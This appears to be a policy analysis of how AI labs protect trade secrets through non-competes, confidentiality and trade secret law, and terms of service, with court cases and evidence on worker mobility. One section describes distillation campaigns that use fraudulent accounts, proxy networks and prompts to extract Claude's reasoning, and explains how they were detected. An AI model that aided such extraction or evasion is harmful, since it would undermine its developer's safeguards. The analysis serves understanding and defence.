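| England | Enforceable only if the employer shows it is reasonable | No fixed limit, but long terms are hard to justify | None |
| China | Enforceable if the engineer had access to secrets and the employer pays | Two years | Generally 30 percent of average pay, or 50 percent for more than a year |

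### When two states' laws conflict

Employers often try to avoid unfavourable law by specifying in the contract which state's law applies and which state's courts will hear disputes. Suppose the engineer worked in Miami under a contract governed by Florida law and has accepted a job in San Francisco. A Florida court would have to enforce the non-compete, but a California court would refuse.

California has taken this position for decades. In a 1998 case, its courts refused to enforce a Maryland company's non-compete against an employee who had taken a job in California. When the legislature passed section 16600.5, it declared that California's policy prevails over other states' laws when someone seeks work in California, according to the bill's text on LegiPlex. But a Florida judge does not have to accept that declaration. Fisher Phillips' *One Year of California's New Non-Compete Law* found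 that, after the section's first year, federal courts had begun to interpret it but no California appeals court had.

Each side can therefore try to get to court first. If the employer gets an injunction in Florida first, the engineer risks penalties there even if the clause is void under California law. Her prospective employer may also hesitate to hire her if it does business in Florida.

California generally bars employers from making people who live and work there give up the protection of its law, unless the employee's own lawyer helped negotiate the contract (Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024)). Delaware courts have suggested a similar exception, according to Jenner & Block's *Florida’s New Employer-Friendly Noncompete Law Signals That It’s Open for Business*. A researcher who hires a lawyer to negotiate a multimillion-dollar offer might make it easier to enforce another state's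 law. Section 16600.5 may prevent this in California, since it has no such exception.

### Injunctions and damages

An employer can ask a court for damages, which compensate it for a loss, or for an injunction, which orders someone to do or stop doing something. Damages are a poor remedy for leaked know-how. An AI lab would have to show how much it lost because a competitor learned, for example, which of several training methods works in large models. Even if the lab could prove the amount, the engineer who leaked the information probably could not pay it.

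*NDAI Agreements* (2025), a paper on how inventors can share ideas safely, describes a further weakness of confidentiality agreements. The injured party can act only after it detects a disclosure, and must then gather evidence and demonstrate harm. Even if an injunction stops further use of the secret, the competitor's engineers will still know it.

A non-compete is easier to enforce by injunction because a new job is easy to prove. If a trial is 18 months away, a 12-month non-compete will expire before it starts, so the ruling on a preliminary injunction usually decides the case. Florida's requirement that courts grant one is therefore very valuable to employers. Even so, courts will not force an engineer to return to her old employer.

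### When the engineer has moved abroad

A court enforces an injunction by fining or jailing people who disobey it. If an engineer now lives in Shanghai and has no property in the United States, an American judge can do little to punish her. Her employer would need help from a Chinese court, and countries have no general duty to enforce each other's judgments. Courts that enforce foreign judgments usually enforce only final awards of a fixed sum of money. A preliminary injunction is not final and does not award money. A court can also refuse to enforce a judgment that conflicts with its own country's public policy.

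The employer could instead sue in China, but a non-compete without pay would be weak there, and a California lab would not have a valid one. The employer would also have to describe its secret to a foreign court to show what the contract protects.

An employer still has some leverage over a former employee abroad. It can pursue a house or bank account she left behind, cancel unvested shares if the contract allows, or sue her new employer if that company does business in the United States. Someone who plans to return has more reason to settle. But these contracts work worst against the people a government is most worried about, those who move permanently to a rival country and work for an organisation that the courts there protect.

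### Confidentiality agreements that act like non-competes

An employer that can't use a non-compete may write a very broad confidentiality agreement instead. In *Beyond Trade Secrecy* (2024), the law professors Camilla Hrdy and Christopher Seaman argue that many confidentiality agreements go well beyond trade secrets and can cover so much of what a worker knows that they act like non-competes. Such an agreement can be worse for the worker than an ordinary non-compete because it often has no end date.

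California courts judge a contract clause by what it does, whatever its title. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), an appeals court voided the confidentiality terms in the contract of a man who had worked in statistical arbitrage, a type of computer-driven trading. The terms defined confidential information so broadly that they would in effect have barred him from the field for life.

If an engineer has promised never to use "any information relating to the training of large models", she could not do her job anywhere without breaking that promise, so a California court would probably treat it as a non-compete. A promise not to disclose "the order and proportions of the data used to train the company's unreleased models" leaves her free to train models for someone else.

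The broad version is also risky for the lab. If a court voids it, the lab may lose contractual protection for the data recipe as well as everything else it covers. The lab can reduce this risk by listing its main categories of secrets in separate clauses and expressly excluding public information and general skill.

Excluding general skill also leaves out most tacit knowledge, such as an engineer's sense of where to look when a training job stalls, even if she developed all of it at one lab.

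### Evidence on job changes

The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's ban on noncompete agreements was a main cause of Silicon Valley's success, because engineers could change employers freely and take what they had learned with them, which spread know-how quickly among local firms. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) recounts that Gilson regarded the ban as a "historical accident" of early lawmaking in California. If Gilson is right, a country can benefit when know-how leaks from one of its firms to another. But his argument relies on comparing regions that also differ in other ways. A later study found that computer workers changed jobs more often in California, but could not rule out local culture as the reason.

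Michigan was a better test. It had banned non-competes since 1905, but in 1985 its legislature repealed the ban in a general reform of antitrust law, apparently without noticing. Twenty pages of legislative analysis do not mention non-competes as a reason for the reform, and a lawyer who practised there at the time recalled, "We backed our way into it." Because the repeal was not a response to trends in the job market, researchers could compare Michigan with states that kept their bans.

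Marx, Strumsky and Fleming used patents to follow 98,468 inventors active before the repeal. A patent names its inventor and usually the employer, so an inventor whose successive patents have different owners has probably changed jobs. After the repeal, inventors in Michigan outside the car industry were 19.8 percent less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in the other states. This figure comes from a 2008 working version. The abstract of the 2009 journal article, *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, reports the same pattern.

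The effect was larger for inventors with skills specific to their firm and for those who specialised in a narrow technical field. Many frontier AI researchers fit both descriptions. However, job changes in Michigan still rose, only by less than expected. The method also misses people who don't patent, which would include many who train AI models.

This result is less encouraging for a government than for an employer. It shows that non-competes can keep people in their jobs, but all the moves counted were within a single state. Stopping an engineer from moving between American labs does nothing to keep know-how in the country.

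### Evidence on leaving the state

In *Regional disadvantage?*, Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) used the same accident to study inventors who left Michigan. They used patents to build career histories for 540,780 inventors, then compared inventors in Michigan with similar ones in states that still banned non-competes. They counted only moves to a new employer in a state with a ban.

| Share of patents showing such a move | Before the change | After the change |
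|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.24% | 0.32% |
| Comparison states | 0.20% | 0.13% |

The rate rose by about a third in Michigan while it fell by about a third elsewhere, so it doubled relative to the comparison states. Moves from Michigan to states that enforced non-competes became less common, which suggests that people were not simply leaving a declining economy. The result also held when the researchers excluded moves to California and when they excluded Michigan's declining industries. They found no similar effect in Ohio, whose law had not changed.

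The increase was largest among the inventors a state would most want to keep. For those whose patents other inventors cited more than the median, the relative increase was 187 percent, compared with 46 percent for the rest. It was 236 percent for those with many collaborators and 37 percent for those with few. Moves were rare, however, and even the higher Michigan rate was about three per thousand patents.

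A non-compete can affect where someone works even if no one sues. The researchers met an engineer in New York whose former employer had threatened to sue when he accepted an offer from a competitor. The competitor moved the job to its California office. The engineer told them that the non-compete "is the only reason I'm working in California today".

A national policy could have the same side effect. An engineer who wants to escape a non-compete in Florida can now move to California and stay in the United States. If every state enforced non-competes, taking a job abroad would be one of the few ways to escape one. But visas, language and family make moving abroad much harder than moving to another state, so the Michigan figures probably overstate how many people would leave.

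### Newer evidence on innovation and pay

Other studies use the many smaller changes that states have made to their laws. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, found that making non-competes easier to enforce led companies to spend more on research but produce fewer patents. The extra spending supports a common defence of non-competes, that firms invest more when they are less afraid of losing staff. But the fall in patents suggests that firms got less from their research, and the researchers also found signs that know-how was spreading less between firms.

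An article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, gives larger estimates for job changes. After a typical increase in enforceability, the share of inventors changing employers fell by 31 percent within five years, and by 64 percent at firms backed by venture capital. A decline in start-ups could not explain the overall drop in innovation, because patenting by established firms also fell substantially. The article explains the drop by pointing to the tacit knowledge inventors carry, including which ideas others have already tried.

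Some people stay in the job market but leave their field. Mueller studied about half a million US inventors between 1976 and 2018 and found that enforceable non-competes pushed them into other industries, where they became less productive. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) found that technical workers in Michigan also became more likely to change industry after 1985, and that those who did earned less. Changing industry keeps know-how from foreign rivals, but a country that wants to stay ahead in AI would lose much of the value of an engineer who went to work on something else.

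Workers who stay in their jobs may also earn less because they have fewer other offers. University of Michigan News' *Locked in* reports an estimate that pay in tech jobs would be 2.5 to 3.5 percent lower if California enforced non-competes as strictly as Florida did in 2017, before the CHOICE Act.

Research on AI in particular is only beginning. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) studies how firms gain from hiring people with AI skills, and uses differences in non-compete enforcement to help separate cause from effect. It cites a finding that executives with non-competes were about 1.8 percent less likely to leave in a given year. This effect is much smaller than those estimated for inventors, partly because the underlying study compares individual executives rather than states before and after a change in the law.

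None of these studies measured whether non-competes keep know-how from reaching foreign competitors. They do suggest that any such benefit would come with slower progress at home. That trade-off might be worthwhile if a secret were decisive for a short time, but the evidence gives little support to long restraints on every skilled worker.

### A national-security exception

Some experts believe that any ban on non-competes should leave room for national security. Andrei Iancu (a former head of the US patent office), Kirti Gupta and Chris Borges made this case against the FTC's proposed rule in *Noncompete Agreements, Innovation, and National Security*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. They accept that non-competes in low-technology work such as food service could be banned with little risk, but want to keep them in high-technology industries. They do not propose a specific exception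 for AI.

They argue that non-competes complement export controls by stopping foreign companies from hiring away people with sensitive knowledge. Their main example is the semiconductor industry, which depends heavily on tacit knowledge. Chinese companies have hired several hundred experienced engineers from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and in 2021 Taiwan prosecuted more than 40 people for revealing chip secrets after Chinese firms hired them. The three also point out that trade secret lawsuits take years, cost millions of dollars, and usually start after the secret has been revealed.

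The argument about timing is strong and also applies to AI. The Taiwanese example is less convincing, because Taiwan already allowed non-competes when these engineers left, and the government used criminal law against the people it caught. The example shows that foreign recruitment is a problem, but not that non-competes prevent it.

On the other side, the law professors Lemley and Lobel (2021), in *Supporting Talent Mobility and Enhancing Human Capital*, call for a ban on non-competes, arguing that competitive job markets encourage innovation and raise wages. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, wants Congress to ban them nationwide and complains that federal enforcement has swung back and forth without a national law. Both argue for a general ban rather than responding to CSIS, but the evidence on innovation supports their arguments even in high-technology fields.

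A broad exception would also be easy to abuse. Nearly every AI company could claim that its work matters to national security and then use the exception mainly against domestic competitors. The government would have no say in which researchers a company pursued.

A narrower exception could avoid much of this. Congress could allow non-competes that bar work only for organisations controlled by listed foreign governments, override state bans only for those clauses, and require employers to pay anyone who loses a job offer because of such a clause. Engineers could still move freely between American labs. The exception would be most useful against foreign-controlled companies that recruit in the United States, where a court could act against both the engineer and the employer. It would do much less to stop someone who had already left the country.

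## Using trade secret law when knowledge is taken

A California lab can't enforce a non-compete against a departing engineer, but it can sue if she takes its trade secrets. Trade secret law applies even without a contract, so the lab may also be able to sue the competitor that receives the information. The lab generally can't sue until someone has taken, disclosed or used a secret, or is clearly about to.

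### What the owner has to prove

In the United States, the owner of a secret usually sues under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, often together with a similar state law. The owner must show that the information is valuable because it is secret, that others could not readily discover it by proper means, and that the owner took reasonable measures to protect it. The data mixture for an unreleased model would normally qualify, and the result of a failed experiment might too.

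Reasonable measures do not have to be perfect. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) of Linwei Ding, who had recently left Google, lists the company's precautions. Google used guards, badges and two-factor logins, logged file transfers, and limited sensitive files to staff who needed them. It trained employees in security and had them sign confidentiality terms. Ding got around several of these measures, but a jury still found that the files he took contained trade secrets. A lab that let every employee open its training records would have a weaker claim.

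The owner must also prove misappropriation, which means acquiring a secret by improper means, such as theft or bribery, or disclosing or using it without permission. A new employer is liable only if it knew or had reason to know that the information had been misappropriated. Discovering a secret independently or working it out by studying a legally obtained product is lawful. Whether distillation counts as misappropriation is unsettled.

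### What to do after a suspected loss

A company that suspects a loss should first preserve the evidence, by copying the departing employee's laptop before reissuing it and saving access logs before they expire. It then has to identify the specific secrets at risk, because a judge can't protect "our training know-how" in general. A letter to the new employer can also help, because an employer that has received a specific warning will find it harder to argue later that it had no reason to know the secrets had been taken improperly.

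In a civil suit, the owner can ask for:

- an injunction against using or disclosing the secret;
- in extraordinary cases, an order to seize a device without warning the person who holds it;
- damages for the owner's loss and for any further gain to the defendant, or a reasonable royalty instead;
- up to twice the damages on top, plus legal fees, if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious.

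For example, if a court sets damages at $10 million, a defendant who misappropriated the secret wilfully and maliciously could owe $30 million plus fees. The owner has three years to sue after it discovered, or should have discovered, the misappropriation.

The owner can also go to the FBI. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes, which differ mainly in whom the thief intends to benefit.

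| | Civil suit | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | The owner | Federal prosecutors | Federal prosecutors |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Required state of mind | Knew or had reason to know the secret was tainted | Meant to benefit someone other than the owner, and meant or knew it would harm the owner | Meant or knew it would benefit a foreign government or a body or agent acting for one |
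| Maximum for one person, per count | Damages only | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

Civil and criminal cases can interfere with each other. When xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025, a criminal investigation was also under way. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li's lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a restraining order, but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself.

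### The conviction of Linwei Ding

Ding was the first person convicted in the US of economic espionage involving AI, although the judge later overturned that part of the verdict. He joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. In May 2022 he began copying text from internal files into the Notes application on his work laptop. He turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, which kept Google's monitoring system from detecting the transfers. In June 2022 a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in China.

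The files described Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on other companies' chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Much of this was know-how for running a large cluster. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports a total of 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages.

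Google first noticed Ding uploading files on 2 December 2023, when he uploaded more to a second account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted all copies, but he did not mention the earlier uploads. The Wire China reports that Google's security staff received a tip about his activities in Beijing on 29 December. He had presented Zhisuan to investors there a month before. Google searched his past network activity only after the tip, and found the earlier uploads. Camera footage showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. The FBI carried out a search on 6 January 2024, the day before Ding was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

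Nineteen months had passed since the first upload. A secret whose value halves every six months would have kept about 11 percent of its value by then. Chip designs probably keep their value longer, but a new training method might not.

In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict Ding of seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. His lawyer had said of the trade secrets that "he never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them" (Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026)). That was not a complete defence, because taking a secret with the required intent is a crime even if the thief never uses it. In June Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*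 (2026)).

The espionage convictions were thrown out. Before the trial, Chhabria had ruled that prosecutors did not need to show that a foreign government had sponsored the theft, Courthouse News reported. But they had to show that when Ding committed the theft, he intended it to benefit China's government or knew that it would. Prosecutors told the jury that the theft took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but their best evidence of his interest in working with state bodies came from autumn 2023. At a hearing in June, they pointed out that Ding had downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023. Chhabria replied that they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft.

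The judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August. In his view, the evidence suggested only that Ding had later developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The ruling limits the reach of the espionage statute. An engineer who takes secrets to a private Chinese company commits theft, but prosecutors can't assume that helping the company means helping the state.

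On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. Ding was appealing his conviction as of October. By comparison, the US Department of Justice reports that Chenguang Gong, an engineer who pleaded guilty to one count of theft after transferring files on missile detection and other military technology, was sentenced to 46 months.

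The government also acted against organisations that no US court had tried. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and on four entities linked to MiraclePlus, the Beijing investment firm whose start-up programme had accepted Zhisuan. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds (China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026)). The State Department used a 2023 law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which it had first applied that February in a case involving a Russian broker, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Such sanctions can hurt a foreign company that ignores US courts, but only if it seeks American funding.

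### General skill and memorised secrets

Trade secret law lets workers use their general skill in a new job, but not a specific secret such as the data recipe for an unreleased model. Much of what workers know is hard to classify as one or the other, such as an engineer's sense that a certain type of experiment rarely works. Courts ask whether other people in the field know the information and how specific it is to the employer's business.

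Most US courts treat a secret taken in memory the same as one taken on paper. In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), the Supreme Court of Washington State held that insurance agents could not use client information they had memorised. Ohio's supreme court reached the same conclusion in 2008, in a case about a pension analyst who had relied on memory to approach his old firm's clients.

The law therefore protects a remembered training recipe as fully as a copied one. But proving that someone used the recipe is much harder, because the agents' former employer could see which clients had moved, while a lab usually can't see whether anyone is using its recipe.

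Some courts have dealt with this through the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which lets a judge temporarily keep someone out of a job that they could not do without drawing on a former employer's secrets. The leading case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond, a PepsiCo manager who knew its pricing and marketing plans, accepted a job at Quaker running competing drinks brands. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no non-compete. A federal appeals court upheld an order that kept him out of the job for about five months, reasoning that he could hardly make decisions at Quaker without using what he knew about PepsiCo.

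The inevitable disclosure doctrine recognises that even honest workers can't choose to forget a former employer's secrets when they change jobs. It suits a lab well because the lab can go to court before a leak, which it might never detect. But the doctrine in effect gives the employer a non-compete that the worker never agreed to and the employer never paid for. A California appeals court rejected it for that reason in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), and other states are divided.

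The federal Act takes a middle position. A judge may restrict someone's work based on evidence that they threaten to misuse a secret, but not "merely on the information the person knows". Suspicious downloads or lies about the new job could count as evidence. The Act also bars orders that conflict with state laws protecting the freedom to work. OpenAI would therefore find it very hard to stop a researcher from moving to Anthropic if they remember its secrets but took no files.

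### xAI's suits and the limits on suing a competitor

xAI's case against Li is mainly about files. Li joined in early 2024 as one of about 20 initial engineers and had access to all of the company's technology. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*, the complaint alleges that he uploaded company data to personal storage on 25 July 2025, three days before resigning to join OpenAI. xAI asked the court to keep him from working there during the case. It also says that he admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, to taking secrets and trying to cover his tracks. He had just sold about $7 million of its shares (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025)). Li denies wrongdoing, and the case was still active in June 2026, according to The Next Web (2026).

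xAI's separate suit against OpenAI, filed in September 2025, did much worse. It accused OpenAI of hiring xAI's staff to get at its secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it in February 2026 because xAI had described the conduct of eight leavers without pointing to any misconduct by OpenAI. xAI alleged that two of them took source code while they were in contact with an OpenAI recruiter, but not that the recruiter had told them to, as Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed* explains.

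The amended complaint came closer to testing how the law treats knowledge carried in memory. It focused on what OpenAI asked Li during recruitment and alleged that he had revealed secrets in reply. Lin dismissed it for good on 15 June. She found that asking candidates about past projects is a routine part of hiring, and that treating it as encouragement to steal would expose employers to liability "any time they inquire about a candidate’s past work" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)). xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential (Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)).

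The ruling does not allow candidates to reveal secrets in interviews. Li could still be liable for any secrets he disclosed, and OpenAI might have been liable if its staff had asked for a specific secret or knowingly used one. Apple's suit against OpenAI may be a better test, because using internal codenames to question candidates, as Apple alleges OpenAI did, is more pointed than asking what they worked on.

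Even an employer with good evidence may not get a court order that stops former employees from working at their new company. In February 2026 a judge agreed with the software company Palantir that three former employees had probably broken confidentiality and non-solicitation agreements when they founded Percepta, an AI start-up. The judge still let them keep working there (Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Gets Partial Win in Fight With Ex-Workers at AI Startup* (2026)).

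### Proving that a competitor used a secret

Evidence that a competitor used a secret is usually on the competitor's own computers. A plaintiff can demand this evidence only if its complaint contains enough facts to survive dismissal. After its suit against OpenAI was dismissed in February, xAI asked for six months to investigate. Judge Lin refused because she expected a company to look into the facts before suing (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026)). Her rule protects defendants from speculative suits, but it also makes well-hidden misappropriation nearly impossible to pursue.

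A finished model makes the problem worse because its weights do not record who suggested a training method, and two labs can arrive at the same method independently. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* draws on older cases about complex software. In one, *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company accused former senior staff of copying its source code for a new competitor. The judge granted a preliminary injunction, partly because the competitor had demonstrated advanced driving abilities implausibly soon after it started.

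A lab could make a similar argument if a competitor solved a problem weeks after hiring someone who knew the answer. The competitor's experiment logs would be better evidence. If they showed that it had tried 40 data mixtures without success before the hire and went straight to the right one afterwards, a court might infer that it had help. The argument would be much less convincing against a leading lab, which could plausibly have found the answer itself.

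### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea add heavier penalties for technologies that the government has designated as vital. Both laws also address the problem that defeated the espionage counts against Ding. Since 2022, Taiwan's National Security Act has set a prison term of five to 12 years for stealing the secrets of a "national core key technology" for a foreign power. Taking such a secret with the intent to use it abroad is a separate offence that carries three to ten years, and prosecutors do not have to show that any government would benefit.

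In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors used the Act to charge a former engineer at the chipmaker TSMC and two people who were working there. The engineer had left for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier of chipmaking machines. Prosecutors alleged that the two let him photograph details of TSMC's most advanced manufacturing process so that Tokyo Electron could improve its machines and win more of TSMC's business. They asked for sentences of seven to 14 years. A US espionage charge on similar facts would probably have failed, because Japan is friendly to Taiwan and Tokyo Electron is a private company.

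South Korea sets a minimum sentence of three years in prison for leaking a "national core technology" abroad. Since July 2025, prosecutors no longer have to prove that the defendant meant the technology to be used abroad, only that the defendant knew it would be. In February 2025, a trial court in Seoul sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years for passing memory-chip technology to the Chinese company CXMT. Prosecutors later alleged that a Samsung researcher had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps into a notebook by hand, which software that monitors file transfers would not have detected.

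Taiwan and South Korea also impose duties on people before anything leaks. Taiwan requires some people who work on designated technology with government funding to get approval before travelling to China. A South Korean company that holds a designated "strategic technology" can name key specialists and make agreements with them that limit their ability to join foreign competitors.

These laws protect AI hardware better than AI methods. Taiwan's first list, published in December 2023, contained 22 technologies. It covered making chips at 14 nanometres or below, including the most advanced AI chips, but not methods for training AI models. South Korea's first strategic technologies were likewise in chips, displays, batteries and biotechnology. Someone who took a training method would normally face only the ordinary trade secret laws.

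A government could add AI training to such a list, but it would have to describe the technology broadly. Taiwan took about a year and a half after passing its law to publish a list, and many algorithmic secrets would be out of date by then. An entry for "unpublished methods for training models above a certain size" would last longer. But it would also put thousands of researchers at risk of long prison sentences, because even judges find it hard to distinguish trade secrets from a researcher's general skill.

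### Suits that suppress competition

Trade secret suits can also hurt people who have taken nothing. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, told Congress in 2025 that aggressive claims can suppress competition. A lab may sue mainly to frighten its remaining staff or to make a start-up's investors nervous. When xAI sued OpenAI, OpenAI accused it of trying to "bully" former employees. OpenAI could afford nine months of litigation before it won, but a company with ten engineers might give up a sound defence or decide not to hire a rival's former employee.

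The federal Act lets a court order an owner who sues in bad faith to pay the defendant's legal fees. It also protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

Requiring owners to identify their secrets early would also help. California's trade secret statute makes them do so with reasonable particularity before they can demand the other side's documents, which stops a company from reading a competitor's files and then deciding what to claim as its secrets. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that the federal Act contains no such rule, so a lab can avoid the requirement by suing under federal law alone.

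## Binding customers, data suppliers and foreign partners by contract

A lab's customers, data suppliers and foreign partners can also learn things that it would rather keep from competitors. The lab has contracts with them too, and courts generally let companies restrict each other more than they let employers restrict workers. California, for instance, bans almost all non-competes for employees, but its supreme court held in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020) that judges should weigh the benefits of a restraint between businesses against its harm to competition. As with employees, breaches are often hard to detect, and they are harder to punish abroad.

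### Terms of service and distillation

The terms of service for most closed models forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs. Some also exclude customers by location or ownership. Anthropic, for example, does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The lab checks compliance using its own records of accounts and requests, and normally closes an account when it finds a breach.

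Labs' main concern is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Toner notes that labs routinely do this with their own models, and that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models this way. Academic researchers also distil commercial models, and most people in the field accept this as long as the result does not compete with the original. Distillation lets a developer shorten or skip some phases of training, though it can't copy a whole model.

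In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | Abilities it targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, using software tools, operating a computer, interpreting images |
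| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, using and coordinating software tools |

Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. This text is useful for training because it shows a model how to reach an answer. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, and DeepSeek could use the grades to train its own model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

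The developers reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access from large networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Across the three campaigns, the average account had about 700 exchanges. A busy programmer could produce that many in a few weeks, so a single account might not look suspicious. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking across accounts for shared payment methods, synchronised timing and tens of thousands of similar prompts. It traced some requests to individual DeepSeek researchers using details attached to the requests.

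Anthropic has a commercial interest in this account, and outsiders can't inspect its logs. But OpenAI and Google reported similar attacks in the same month, and Lawfare mentions one on Gemini that involved 100,000 queries. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had identified, and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

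Officials and researchers disagree about how much Chinese developers gain from distillation. According to CyberScoop, the advisory called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy. Toner had testified in April that public evidence left its importance unclear, and that it was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. The agencies may have secret evidence, but the public figures fit Toner's view better. If each exchange ran to 2,000 words, MiniMax obtained about 26 billion words, less than one percent of the several trillion used to train a frontier model. That is too little to replace the main phase of training, but it could still help a good deal in later phases, where a small amount of well-chosen data has a large effect.

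### How labs and the government responded

Anthropic built software to recognise distillation, shared technical clues with other labs and cloud providers, and tightened checks on the education, research and start-up accounts that fraudsters exploited most. Just Security reports that closing accounts achieved little by itself because new ones replaced them within hours. In October 2026 Anthropic also added a function called "preserved thinking", which stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Unlike an account ban, this works even when the lab doesn't know who the customer is.

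Toner warns that stricter controls will wrongly flag customers' legitimate use and could make US products less competitive. They could also draw staff and money away from work on other threats, such as break-ins and disloyal employees.

The government has mostly responded with accusations and investigations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told federal agencies about the campaigns. Six days later, two House committees opened an investigation, citing unauthorised distillation among their concerns, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). Their November report recommends penalising those who extract capabilities illicitly. Zhou found that, as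 of mid-October, the government had put no developer on the Entity List for distillation. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, was already on it for other reasons.

Some Chinese releases have since slipped. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays in releasing models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5 to both the labs' new safeguards and US limits on overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), but that forecast concerns access to chips rather than the safeguards. Because both kinds of restriction tightened at about the same time, it is unclear from the delays how much the safeguards achieved.

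### Whether a court would enforce the terms

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) doubt that US courts would enforce many of these terms. When they wrote, AI developers had suspended accounts, but none had sued for damages or an injunction.

A lab first has to show that the customer agreed to the terms. Courts generally enforce "clickwrap" terms, which a user must click to accept, but not "browsewrap" terms, which only appear on a website. The leading labs can show agreement by people who open accounts, but this is harder for someone who never logs in. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a court rejected Meta's contract claim against a company that had collected public posts without using an account.

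Copyright law is a bigger obstacle. It protects works by human authors, so a lab probably has no copyright in its model's answers, and several labs' terms give the customer whatever rights exist. Federal copyright law also overrides, or "preempts", some contract claims that would create a similar right. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), a song-lyrics website sued Google for copying lyrics in breach of its terms. The website didn't own the lyrics, and a federal appeals court in New York rejected its claim. Henderson and Lemley consider distillation almost the same situation.

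In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California ruled that a social network could not use its terms of service to build a "private copyright system" over its users' posts. But several appeals courts follow *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), which enforced a contract that barred commercial use of an uncopyrightable database. The outcome of a lab's suit may therefore depend on where it sues.

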